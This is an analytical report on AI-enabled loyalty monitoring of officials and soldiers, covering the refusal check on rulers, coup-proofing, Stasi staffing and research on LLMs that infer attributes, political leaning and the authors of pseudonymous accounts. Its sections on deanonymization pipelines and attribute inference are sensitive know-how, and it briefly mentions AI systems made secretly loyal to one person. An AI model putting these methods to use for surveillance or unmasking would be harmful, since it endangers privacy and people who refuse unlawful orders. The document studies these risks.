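# AI monitoring of officials and soldiers as a substitute for their loyalty

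## Why rulers depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse

Loyalty monitoring means collecting and analysing information about the people who work for a ruler to find out which of them are disloyal or predict which will become so. These people, called cooperators here, are the officials, police officers and soldiers whose work a ruler needs to govern or use force. Rulers have long used informers and secret police to watch their own staff, but the work was slow and expensive because somebody had to listen to the conversations and read the letters. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of that listening and reading. If it does this well enough, a ruler could get obedience from unwilling cooperators without replacing them.

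Rulers need other people to arrest demonstrators, collect taxes and drive tanks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, starts from the point that even dictators rely on others, so power is spread among military personnel, civil servants and the wider workforce. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power" throughout history.

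Officials and soldiers can refuse a ruler's orders, and the limit this places on the ruler's power can be called the refusal check. A police commander doesn't have to be a hero to refuse to fire on a crowd. He may think the order is illegal, his sister may be in the crowd, or he may suspect that the ruler will soon lose power and that prosecutors will then investigate who fired. The check also often works without anyone refusing. A ruler who expects his troops to refuse an order has good reason not to give it, since an open refusal would show the rest of the army that refusing is possible. Counting refusals therefore understates the check, and outsiders will find it hard to judge how much of it remains in a given regime.

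### What cooperators can do against a ruler

Surveillance of the population does not remove rulers' dependence on officials and soldiers. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", because cameras may find the dissident but someone still has to make the arrest, and that person can shirk, defect or disobey. Shirking, defection and disobedience differ in how many people they require and what evidence they leave for an investigator.

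Shirking is the least visible form of refusal. An official who loses a file, or a patrol that arrives twenty minutes late, has technically followed orders, and the reluctance looks much like incompetence. A leak needs only one person with access. In 2019 a member of China's political establishment gave The New York Times several hundred pages of internal documents on the mass detention of Muslims in Xinjiang. A soldier can also desert alone, but desertion hurts a ruler mainly when many do it, as in Syria after 2011, when thousands of soldiers left the government's army.

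When someone openly refuses an order, the ruler has nothing left to detect, so he would want a warning beforehand. Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army in 1989, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A court martial sent him to prison, other officers led the army into the city, and the crackdown went ahead. The leadership could work around one refusal, even a general's, but it could hardly have worked around twenty.

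A coup takes preparation, because the plotters have to find one another and talk. Forethought reports over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough where the plotters could keep other units from intervening. A general who wants to overthrow an elected government still needs soldiers who will not refuse him. According to Forethought, he rarely finds them in mature democracies, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Soldiers' ability to refuse therefore protects governments as well as limiting them, and a tool that weakened this ability would be useful to whoever controlled the tool, whether or not they held office.

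### Coup-proofing and the price of loyalty

Coup-proofing refers to measures a ruler takes to make a coup by the security forces less likely, or less likely to succeed. One common measure is to maintain a rival force. Saudi Arabia has a National Guard separate from its regular army, and Iran has its Revolutionary Guards, so anyone who plots in one force has to defeat or win over the other. Another is to recruit from the ruler's family or ethnic group. Under the Assads, Syria gave many of its most sensitive commands to Alawites, members of the ruling family's religious minority, who could expect to suffer if the family fell. Rulers also rotate commands before commanders can build a following, and use informers to report what officers say to each other. Some armies add political officers, regime loyalists who watch and indoctrinate the members of a unit.

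Of these measures, only informers and political officers give the ruler new information about who is loyal. The others are mostly ways of coping with not knowing. A ruler rotates all his colonels because he cannot tell which one is plotting, and as a result they barely know their regiments. Keeping a rival force leaves him with two armies that may work badly together in a war. If a monitoring system could show him which colonel to worry about, he might be able to rely less on rotation and rival forces. Loyalty monitoring would therefore appeal even to a ruler who faces no plot at the moment.

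The same ignorance affects whom a ruler hires. A capable deputy is useful but dangerous, because the skills that run a ministry well can also serve a conspiracy. Political scientists call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first model of it and previews a new one he is building with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja. The earlier model assumed the ruler already had a vizier (a right-hand man) and placed the threat outside the palace. In the new model, the ruler meets a candidate of random competence and decides whether to recruit him. The threat comes from the recruit, who may attempt a coup and, if he wins, becomes the next ruler and faces the same hiring problem.

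A competent agent helps the ruler extract rents, the income and advantages that come with holding power, but the ruler must share enough of them that a coup is not worth attempting. Gehlbach derives three kinds of regime from this trade-off. A ruler too inept to be confident of winning a contest for power recruits nobody, because keeping a deputy loyal would take more rents than the deputy would add. Idi Amin, who had no regular right-hand man in eight years of ruling Uganda, is the example. Very large rents also discourage recruitment, because they give any deputy more to seize. Most dictators who do recruit choose someone of middling competence, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Only a very able ruler can take on a very able deputy, and only if one is available, as İsmet İnönü was for Kemal Atatürk.

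Gehlbach's preview does not discuss surveillance, but the model can be extended to cover it. If the ruler gets early warning of a plot, the deputy's chance of winning falls, so the share that keeps him loyal falls too, and a ruler of Amin's type might now be able to hire a deputy. On this reasoning, loyalty monitoring could make a dictatorship better run as well as safer for the dictator. But the person who runs the monitoring is also in a position to plot. Stalin had two successive heads of his secret police shot, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov.

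### Watching people and replacing them

AI could weaken the check that possible refusal places on a ruler in two ways, which much of the discussion conflates. A ruler could use AI to watch the people he relies on as they do their jobs (loyalty monitoring), or to do those jobs in their place (replacement). Margarita Simonyan, who heads the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist and need neither a salary nor insurance. Such presenters also cannot protest as Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022, when she walked onto the set of a live news programme on Russian state television with an anti-war sign.

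Forethought's argument is almost entirely about the danger of replacing officials and soldiers with an AI workforce "singularly loyal" to one leader. Drones and robots would take the place of soldiers, and software would take the place of civil servants who might have refused an order or blown the whistle. Forethought mentions that loyal AI systems could surveil the population and political opponents, but says little about using them to watch the soldiers who remain. The scenarios also require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can do physical work. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all this was well beyond the systems of the day.

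Monitoring officials and soldiers requires less advanced technology than replacing them, because the AI only has to analyse records about the people who police a riot, not police it itself. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians "cannot perfectly observe" what they prefer or how they behave, and that AI is making both easier to observe. She notes that states now collect more data on their own officials, and that AI tools can merge and analyse records once held in separate systems. She concludes that illiberal leaders can now identify and punish, at scale, the bureaucrats they consider disloyal.

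That strong claim combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others. Officials' behaviour leaves records, such as logins, messages and case files closed or left open, but their preferences leave none directly. A ruler who knows far more about what his officials do may therefore still be guessing what they would do if he gave a different kind of order. Even when he can identify people, punishing them takes investigators, courts and jailers, whose cooperation he also needs. Nagawa writes about bureaucrats, though, and a soldier in barracks leaves different records from a clerk at a terminal.

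Replacing a soldier with a machine removes his chance to refuse and gives a new kind of power to whoever builds and maintains the machine. A soldier under watch keeps his rifle and can still refuse, but monitoring changes what he expects to happen to him if he does. Monitoring therefore works mainly through fear, which depends on other people continuing to do their jobs. A ruler may well automate some posts and watch the people in the rest more closely, since each of them would then matter more.

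### From data to deterrence

Suppose an interior ministry wants to know which of its police officers would refuse to break up a demonstration. It first has to collect data, perhaps work messages, phone records, attendance, bank transactions and reports from superiors. From these it has to infer something the officers have good reason to hide, either an attitude (he despises the president) or an intention (he will not turn up on Friday). The system then flags some of the officers, usually because their scores have passed a threshold that someone chose. An investigator looks at each flagged officer and decides whether the suspicion is justified. If it is, or if the ministry does not care, someone dismisses, transfers or jails him. This also deters the officers who were never flagged, who see or hear about what happened and adjust their behavior.

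Most of the value to the ruler comes from that last step, deterrence, because he cannot imprison the whole police force and still rely on it. But the earlier steps do not automatically produce deterrence. Officers have a reason to stay in line if they believe the system catches the disloyal, but less of one if they come to believe it picks people more or less at random, because good behaviour would no longer protect them. A system that can infer almost nothing about officers' loyalty may still deter them for as long as they think it works.

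The base rate is the share of the monitored group that is disloyal in the sense the monitoring system tests for. A false positive is a loyal person whom the system flags. Recall is the share of disloyal people whom the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are disloyal. Recall on its own means little, because a ministry can reach 100 per cent by flagging everyone, which makes precision equal to the base rate. When the base rate is low, even a fairly accurate system will flag more loyal people than disloyal ones.

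Changing the threshold for flagging people reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* finds that a continuing struggle over this trade-off underlies China's regulation of AI. The authorities must decide how many mistakes they can tolerate, and whether punishing innocent people is less dangerous than missing real opponents. Local officials are part of this struggle and have strong incentives of their own, because Beijing evaluates them on goals for keeping order. Both errors probably do more harm to a ruler when the people monitored are officials and soldiers rather than ordinary citizens. An opponent the system misses may command a regiment. When it flags an innocent man, the ruler may lose someone whose work he needs, and the man's armed colleagues may conclude that loyalty won't protect them either.

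### Disloyal to whom, and how

All these measures assume that someone has defined "disloyal", which can mean at least four different things. Disloyalty to the ruler is the meaning that matters when officials and soldiers act as a check by refusing orders. It can be the opposite of disloyalty to the constitution. American military officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, so one who refused a president's order to close down Congress would be disloyal to the president by keeping that oath. Nagawa writes of bureaucrats whom leaders "consider disloyal", which means that the leader decides who counts as disloyal.

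Monitoring can also help protect constitutional government. Forethought wants AI companies to log how people use powerful systems and review the logs against each user's role and duties, to catch anyone preparing a coup, including senior executives. A suspicious dictator would want a technically similar system, but the two would differ in whom they serve and who can inspect them.

Corruption is also distinct from disloyalty. An official who takes bribes may be entirely loyal, and a ruler may even prefer him to an honest one because evidence of the bribes gives the ruler leverage over him. An official with spotless accounts may still refuse to falsify an election count. A ruler can also use a corruption charge to remove someone he distrusts for other reasons, in which case the file will record a bribe even though the motive was political.

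Most screening of staff in sensitive jobs, much of it lawful, is about security risk. The usual term is insider threat, meaning a person with authorised access who steals, leaks, sabotages or commits violence. Someone who sells secrets to pay gambling debts fits this definition but may have no opinion of the ruler. A colonel who has privately decided not to fire on a crowd has stolen and leaked nothing, so he may have an excellent security record until he refuses.

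People who sell or write about monitoring systems often describe a tool built for one of these purposes as if it served another. The mistake is easy to make because the tools use similar data, such as unusual logins, odd payments and changes in whom somebody talks to. But a system learns from the cases its builders give it. If those cases were convicted embezzlers, the system has learned to recognize embezzlement, and doing that well is only weak evidence that it could identify officers who would disobey.

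## How many people loyalty monitoring took before AI, and which of them AI could replace

For most of the twentieth century, a ruler who wanted to know what his officers were thinking had to post people beside them to watch. In 1918 the Bolsheviks needed former tsarist officers to lead the new Red Army but did not trust them, so they paired commanders with commissars, party loyalists who had to countersign orders. Stalin abolished and restored this dual command more than once before he ended it in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad. The political officers stayed on as the commanders' deputies, responsible for morale and propaganda. In 1941 the Red Army had political officers down to company level, and a company at full strength had 100 to 200 men.

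Everyone in a company knew who the political officer was and could be careful around him. The Soviet secret police also kept special departments inside the army, whose informers were harder to avoid. These departments did not answer to the commander of the unit they watched, so two organisations reported on him, and each could also report on the other.

Non-communist rulers built similar systems. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath Party placed political officers in the army, and several security agencies watched the officers and one another. By the 1990s one of these agencies, the Special Security Organisation, was watching the Republican Guard, the elite force meant to protect Saddam from the rest of the army.

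### Whether political officers prevent coups

Matthews (2022), in *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town* (*Journal of Peace Research*), tested the effect of political officers on coups in a sample of dictatorships from 1950 to 2010. The study treats the planning of a coup and its execution as separate phases. Political officers live among the soldiers and report to the regime, so they should be good at noticing a plot. But they are scattered across many units and have no force of their own, so they should be of little use once a coup begins. A rival armed force should have the opposite strengths, since it can fight the plotters but is badly placed to discover their plans.

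Consistent with this account, Matthews found strong evidence that political officers are "incredibly effective coup detectors, but not coup resisters". This is probably the best evidence that monitoring soldiers from the inside can work, and detection is the part of the job that AI might take over.

This evidence is still historical rather than experimental. Mozambique, one of Matthews's examples, introduced political officers in 1978, three years after a failed coup, and then went more than 40 years without another attempt, despite a long civil war. But it also had a strong ruling party, and earlier research credits such parties with lowering the risk of coups on their own. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but they cannot show how many coup attempts the same party would have faced without political officers. If the political officers did reduce coup attempts, they may have done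 so by catching plotters or by deterring others from plotting. Software that reads messages could match them at catching plotters, but it could frighten people either less or more than a political officer who eats in the same mess.

### What it cost armies to be watched

This protection often made armies fight worse. Lev Mekhlis, who headed the Red Army's political administration, went to the Crimea in 1942 as Stalin's representative and interfered constantly in the command of the front. The Germans destroyed the front in May, and Stalin demoted him. Iraq's army fought poorly for much of its war with Iran, while Saddam kept tight control over his commanders. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he gave them more freedom and better training, and in 1988 they retook it. Neither case isolates the effect of monitoring. Iraq also used chemical weapons on a large scale, and Iran was exhausted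 by 1988.

Monitoring can damage an army in at least two ways, and AI would affect them differently. A commissar with a veto slows decisions and may make bad ones. A ruler who relied instead on software that only reads messages could let his commanders make their own decisions. But officers who know they are being watched also avoid taking initiative and avoid each other. Before the American invasion of 2003, Saddam restricted contact between the commanders of neighbouring units, because the contact they needed to coordinate a defence could also have helped them plan a coup. Officers who expect software to analyse every call may cut their contacts without being ordered to.

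### The Stasi's numbers

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, left unusually full records of how many people this work took. Gieseke's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, part of the German federal archive's handbook on the ministry, puts the Stasi's full-time staff at about 91,000 in its last years. The Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, puts the number of informers at about 189,000 in 1989, or one for every 89 citizens.

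The Stasi watched the army far more closely than it watched the public. Its Main Department I was responsible for nearly 300,000 soldiers and civilian employees in 1986. It had 22,585 informers in 1987 and 2,223 staff posts in 1989. That is roughly one informer for every 13 people watched and one post for every 135, though the figures come from different years and some of the informers were outside the army. The department's officers had offices inside the headquarters of the army and the border troops, according to Wenzel's *Die Grenztruppen der DDR und die Schleusungen des MfS*, but the army's leadership had no authority over them.

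Half of the department's posts were for informer handlers, which works out to about 20 informers each. Bürgerkomitee Dresden (1992), a citizens' committee that analysed the Stasi's Dresden office, similarly found that a handler there usually ran between 15 and 30 informers and also kept files on suspects. Twenty was probably close to a practical limit, because a handler had to meet his informers, keep their confidence and write up what they told him.

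All this effort produced few cases. In 1988 Main Department I had 59 full investigations and 312 checks on individuals, or about one open case for every 800 people it watched and one for every 60 informers. So few cases could mean that the army was mostly loyal, that the informers kept people quiet, or that the disloyal hid well.

Desertion gives a slightly better test, because the Stasi found out when it had missed someone. In an internal report (MfS 1987), it counted 25 investigations in 1986 of soldiers it had stopped from deserting abroad, up from 18 the year before. The report also describes two pairs of sentries who escaped together and ten soldiers who escaped alone, six of them after shooting, disarming, locking up or threatening the man on guard with them. So a dense network of informers missed these 14 soldiers. We can't know the true detection rate, because some of the 25 might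 have changed their minds if the Stasi had not stopped them.

### Which tasks AI can take over

AI is already useful for the parts of a secret police force's work that consist of processing records: reading letters, filing what the force learns, connecting one file with another and judging who is dangerous. It is much less useful for recruiting informers, listening to conversations, interrogating suspects and arresting them.

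The Stasi employed 2,192 officers to monitor the mail in October 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. Staff in postal uniforms worked in hidden rooms at 15 sorting offices, where they compared envelopes with boards of wanted names and addresses. Couriers took the selected letters to Stasi buildings, where officers steamed them open, copied them and sealed them again, usually within 12 hours. The officers also kept a card index of who wrote to whom, filed by name, and added to it from the police register of residents. From the 1970s the Stasi used machines to open and close envelopes. This sped up the opening, but people still had to read the letters, and the mail-control staff grew by 41.5 per cent between 1979 and 1983.

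Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can now do that reading. They can summarise, translate and sort messages by topic, and pick out veiled references that a keyword search would miss. Speech recognition lets them cover phone calls too by turning recordings into text, although poor lines and little-used dialects still cause errors. The Stasi rationed its listening. Its rules, held in the Stasi-Mediathek, required a form for each order and approval from the minister or a deputy for some kinds of order. A state that already stores its officers' calls can have software transcribe all of them.

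The Stasi began putting its records on computers in the late 1960s, and filing needed little AI even then. The large gain has been in connecting records. A database query that takes seconds now replaces the card index of letter writers. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how China combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to watch the Uyghur population in Xinjiang. That system targets citizens, but the technical work of joining databases is the same for officials. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials, for embezzlement and nepotism rather than disloyalty, before local governments began to roll it back in 2019.

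It is harder to say whether AI could replace the people who do the judging. A model can classify a colonel's message as bitter, but someone has to decide whether the colonel is dangerous. Software can also rank 10,000 officers by suspicion, but the rulers still have to choose the threshold that *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes.

People still have to recruit the informers. Most of the Stasi's informers cooperated out of conviction, fewer for money and fewest because of blackmail, and they typically stayed for six to ten years or longer. Software could suggest whom to approach, but such long relationships depend on a handler the informer trusts. Informers also hear what no device records, such as a conversation on a walk. But the Stasi needed so many of them partly because most conversations in the 1980s weren't recorded. Officers now do much of their talking on phones, so AI may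 be able to collect part of what informers used to report.

Interrogation and arrest also still need people. A chatbot can question a suspect and compare his answers with his phone records, but guards have to bring him to the room and keep him there. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi's investigation branch had 1,225 full-time staff, and a separate branch made the arrests. People in these jobs could refuse to do them, which is the gap Lian describes between seeing disloyalty and acting against it.

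### Reading the messages of 10,000 officers

A commentary from CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, argued that AI surveillance needs far fewer resources than the Stasi did, because software can read text messages without paid readers. To see roughly how far this is true, suppose an army has 10,000 officers who each send 50 messages per working day, and the ministry can collect them all. Suppose also that a human reader takes 15 seconds per message and can read for six hours a day.

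The officers send 500,000 messages a day, which would take about 2,083 hours to read. The ministry would need 347 full-time readers, one for every 29 officers, and they would spend about 520,000 hours reading in a year of 250 working days. Few of them would remember what they had read three days earlier, so they would miss most patterns that run across several people's messages.

If a language model reads everything and passes on only the suspicious messages, the number of human reviewers needed depends on how many messages it flags. Each flagged message takes a reviewer longer, say five minutes, because he has to look at the rest of the conversation and find out who the people are.

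| Share of messages flagged | Messages to review each day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 7 |
| 0.5% | 2,500 | 35 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 69 |
| 5% | 25,000 | 347 |

If the model flags 0.5 per cent of messages, the ministry needs a tenth of the staff it needed without AI. If it flags 5 per cent, the ministry needs as many people as before, because a flagged message takes 20 times as long as an unflagged one. The saving therefore depends more on how few messages the model flags than on how fast it reads them. If each message takes 600 tokens (the word fragments that models process), including instructions and context, and a million tokens cost one dollar, processing a day's messages costs only 300 dollars.

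Investigating the messages that pass review is a bigger problem for the ministry. Suppose the software flags 0.5 per cent of messages and the 35 reviewers dismiss 98 per cent of those. They would still send investigators 50 messages a day, or 12,500 a year, which is more than one for every officer in the army. Many would concern the same people, so there would be fewer cases than messages. But at the rate the Stasi's army department opened cases, 10,000 officers would produce about 12 open cases at a time. A ministry that can read everything may therefore need more investigators than one that could read very little, or it will have to ignore most of what the software finds.

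It could use a second model to do the reviewing, or give each reviewer 30 seconds instead of five minutes. Either would cut the staff further but undermine the check that the reviewers provide. Even reviewers with enough time may be a weak check. Tech Policy Press (2026) summarises a warning from Nicolas Spatola, a researcher in social psychology, that systems built for efficiency can push officials to defer to the machine, making human oversight a formality. He is writing about public administration in general. A reviewer in a secret police force has an extra reason to defer, because he will have to explain himself if he clears an officer who later joins a coup.

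### Who would still have to be loyal

AI would therefore replace many of the readers, listeners and filing clerks, but not the handlers, investigators, interrogators and arresting officers. How much less a ruler would then rely on people depends on whose loyalty was hard to keep. The 2,192 officers who controlled the mail were only about 2 per cent of the Stasi's full-time staff, and a clerk who reads letters rarely has to decide whether to fire on a crowd.

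Rulers may not need devoted followers for the jobs that remain. Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel studied the careers of 15,000 Argentine military officers for a book that the University of Copenhagen (2026) describes. They argue that even extreme acts of repression often come from an ordinary fear of a stalled career. A ruler can use that fear to find people who will make arrests. But it doesn't make them loyal, because someone who arrests colonels to get promoted might also work for a rival who offers a better post.

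AI also makes rulers depend on a new group, the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the system. Critics of the idea that AI can free rulers from unreliable subordinates call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Rome's emperors and later auctioned off the throne. The engineers influence which signs of disloyalty raise an alert and who receives it. They could hold back a warning for a few hours or lower a friend's score, and a ruler without technical knowledge would struggle to notice. Even if he noticed a late alert, it would look much like an ordinary fault.

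East Germany's rulers faced a version of this problem. The ruling party had an office to supervise the Stasi, but Gieseke reports that its staff were themselves Stasi officers on special assignment. The party's leaders therefore relied on the Stasi for part of what they knew about it. In 1986 the party also cut the number of senior Stasi posts under this kind of supervision from 94 to 37.

With AI, fewer people would have the power to distort what the ruler sees. A Stasi handler who lied could falsify the reports of about 20 informers, while an engineer could alter the results for every officer in the army by changing a threshold. Five engineers could also conspire more easily than a thousand handlers, but they are easier to pay well and to watch. Much as he might keep two armies, a ruler could have two teams run separate systems and compare the results, as long as someone he trusts can understand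 the comparison.

The engineers also have no troops, which makes them weaker than the real praetorians. They resemble the political officers in Matthews's study, who could see a coup coming but not stop it. An engineer can keep a ruler from seeing a plot, but somebody else has to remove the ruler. The danger is therefore an alliance between an engineer and a general, which would succeed only if monitoring missed both.

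The evidence for the argument is mostly analogy so far. After IT specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the Kremlin offered tech workers subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and it later exempted many of them from mobilisation. This shows that a regime at war considered them hard to replace, but not that any of them distorted what Vladimir Putin was told. Forethought raises a related possibility, also without a known case in government, that someone could build an AI system secretly loyal to one person. That loyalty could remain after the engineer who put it there had left, and Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects would be the most likely to try this.

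Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI themselves and would have to rent it from abroad. Renting appeals to a ruler who fears his own people for the same reason that rulers have long hired foreign forces. Bahrain recruits many of its police from Pakistan, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince hired an American contractor to raise a battalion of foreigners, partly because foreigners have no local following and no relatives in rival factions. An engineer at an American company similarly has little to gain from helping one Emirati general against another.

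But a foreign company that runs a ruler's loyalty monitoring must obey its own government. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre central to the United Arab Emirates' AI plans, which puts it partly under American law. In June 2026 an export-control order from the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose loyalty monitoring ran on one of those models would have had to do without it until then. The company running the system might also learn which of his officers he suspected, which would interest any foreign intelligence service.

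The risk that a foreign supplier will cut off access to a model is smaller for loyalty monitoring than for plans to automate a whole government, because sorting messages does not require the best model available. A ministry can use a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it on the ministry's own computers, where no foreign supplier can switch it off. The ministry would then need its own engineers, and the ruler would again have to trust them.

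## Inferring hidden political attitudes from writing and digital traces

Software can read an officer's messages cheaply, but an officer who despises the ruler is unlikely to say so in them. Loyalty monitoring therefore depends on inferring what a person has not stated from what he has. Language models infer some facts well, such as where someone lives, but are less accurate about political party. Inferring whether a soldier would obey an order is much harder.

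### How a language model guesses what a writer left out

The person running the model gives it everything an author has written and names the attribute to infer, such as income or home city. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces typical instructions to reason step by step through the comments and then return the three best guesses. The model doesn't have to be trained on this author, or on other authors whose attributes are known, because it relies on associations it learned from its original training text.

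*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of language models' ability to infer personal attributes from text. In one of its examples, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, placed the commuter in Melbourne, because drivers there make this unusual turn. A person could have done the same after looking up hook turns.

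Staab and colleagues measured how often such guesses are right, using 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could work out about each author's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They kept the 1,066 labels they were fairly sure of and tested nine models against them. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5 per cent of the labels, and one of its top three was right for 95.2 per cent. It did best on sex (97.8 per cent) and worst on income (62.5 per cent). Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240th of the time.

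These figures overstate how well GPT-4 finds hidden facts. The researchers could only label what a careful reader could infer, so the test excluded anything an author had kept out of his comments. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and none of the eight attributes they tested was political. The study is better evidence that a model can replace a human reader than that it can notice what the human would miss.

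Later systems have similar reported accuracy. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoProfiler, a 2025 system that divides the work among four language-model agents, got 85 to 92 per cent of attributes right. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a method that also returns the posts behind each guess, which an investigator would find useful. The paper counts a guess as successful if it is exact, equivalent in meaning or compatible at the level of detail being tested. Accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare because more generous rules produce higher scores.

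### Guessing which party someone supports

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, directly tested whether language models can infer people's political leaning from what they write online. They studied 3,511 Debate.org users, split almost equally between self-declared Republicans and Democrats, and about 2,000 Reddit users. They labelled each Reddit user by the partisan forum whose members approved of that user's comments, then removed the comments from those forums and gave the models the rest. For each text, a model guessed the author's party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

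They scored the guesses with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional classifier, one text at a time | 0.612 | 0.579 |
| GPT-4o, one text at a time | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o, a user's non-political texts combined | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o, a user's political texts combined | 0.750 | 0.829 |

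GPT-4o barely beat the older classifiers when it had only a single text. Most of the improvement on Reddit came from combining many texts by the same person and relying on the ones where the model was most confident. Its score rose with its confidence, from about chance on the texts where it was least confident to above 0.8 on those where it was most confident. Combining texts this way would help a ministry that holds years of messages from each officer.

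Scores also varied by topic. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from posts about religion, nearly as high as from political arguments, but lower from posts about sports, music and fashion. Some of the useful cues were names that have become associated with one side of American politics, such as Tesla and Taylor Swift.

The United States is a favourable place to run this test because it has two large parties and many people's tastes correlate with their vote. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their users were more willing than average to reveal their politics, and that the study covered only American politics in English. In an army where every officer claims to support the ruling party, a model would have far fewer cues to use. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably score higher on the same data, but they still can't use cues that the writer left out.

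### Linking anonymous accounts to named people

Some officers will say what they think under a false name. The ministry then only has to identify who wrote the post, because the post already states the attitude. Lermen and colleagues tested how well language models can identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts, using accounts whose owners the researchers already knew.

In one experiment, researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each account to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

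A larger experiment matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised the accounts, a search program picked the 100 most similar to each profile, and other models chose the most likely candidate and checked the match. The system found 45.1 per cent of the people when the threshold was set so that 99 per cent of the returned matches were right. An older statistical method, adapted from research on film ratings, found 0.1 per cent.

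At 90 per cent precision, recall fell only from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 per cent with 89,000, so the 10,000 officers in the earlier example would not be too many to search. But the ministry usually doesn't know whether an anonymous critic is an officer at all, and if most critics are civilians, many matches will be wrong unless the system is good at declining to guess. Lermen and colleagues estimated the effect of having few true matches, using Reddit accounts they had split in two. Even if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, their system could find about 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision.

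People who write more are much easier to identify. Among Reddit users who discussed films, the system identified 3.1 per cent of those who had mentioned only one film in both halves of their split profile, but 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. An officer who posts one complaint is therefore much harder to identify than one who runs a channel for years.

People who link their forum account to LinkedIn are making little effort to hide, so recall would probably be lower for a careful officer. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong matches to change less, because a well-calibrated system should decline to guess when it has too little evidence. Even with lower recall, this is probably the most useful of these methods to a ruler, since the officer has already stated his opinion. It would become less useful once officers learned that it worked, because many would stop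 posting.

### Likes, journeys and purchases

Researchers were predicting personal traits from other data well before language models could do it from text. Lee and colleagues list Facebook likes, browsing histories, personal websites and music listening among the sources. These methods could be surprisingly accurate, but they worked best with plenty of data on each person and a model trained carefully for the task. Training a model to predict loyalty is a problem for a ministry, because it would need a large group of officers whose real loyalty it already knew.

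Some of the best-known results on location and other records are about identifying people rather than inferring their attitudes. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2013 finding that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. In other early work, researchers matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. An army already knows which phone it issued to which officer, so it gains little from identifying him and needs to know what he was doing at each place and time.

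A phone's location can show that a captain spent an hour near an opposition lawyer's office, but he may have been visiting a dentist in the same building. Purchases and photographs are similarly ambiguous. A photograph may show him next to a known critic of the government at a wedding, but not what the two men think of each other. Records like these can help an investigator decide whom to question, but they rarely establish what that person believes.

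People also change the traces they leave. A 2022 New York Times report, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old who had spent most of his adult life petitioning the Chinese government. To reach Beijing, he turned off his phones, paid in cash and bought several train tickets to false destinations. An officer can't do this as easily, because his superiors expect him to answer his phone and may ask why it was off. The same report called the new predictive technologies "largely unproven".

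### What happens when people hide

Staab and colleagues also tested what GPT-4 could infer after a commercial anonymisation tool had removed names, places, dates and numbers from the comments. Its accuracy on location fell from about 86 to about 55 per cent. Across the attributes the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 43.9 per cent where the author had more or less stated the fact, but only from 69.2 to 61.5 per cent in the hardest cases, of which there were very few. The tool removed place names but often left in slang and context that revealed the author's attributes.

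Newer defences use language models to hide the clues in a person's writing. *GRASP* (2026) describes a method in which two models take turns, one inferring what it can from a text and the other editing out the clues. It trains a single small model to do both jobs, so that a person could run it on his own computer without sending his text to a company he doesn't trust.

Rewriting does much less to hide who the author is. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested several rewriting tools on messages people send to chatbots and found that they had a negligible effect on re-identifying the authors. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) suggests part of the reason. Light edits can leave an author's style intact, while heavy ones can damage the meaning. Clues also build up across an account's history, so cleaning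 each text separately isn't enough.

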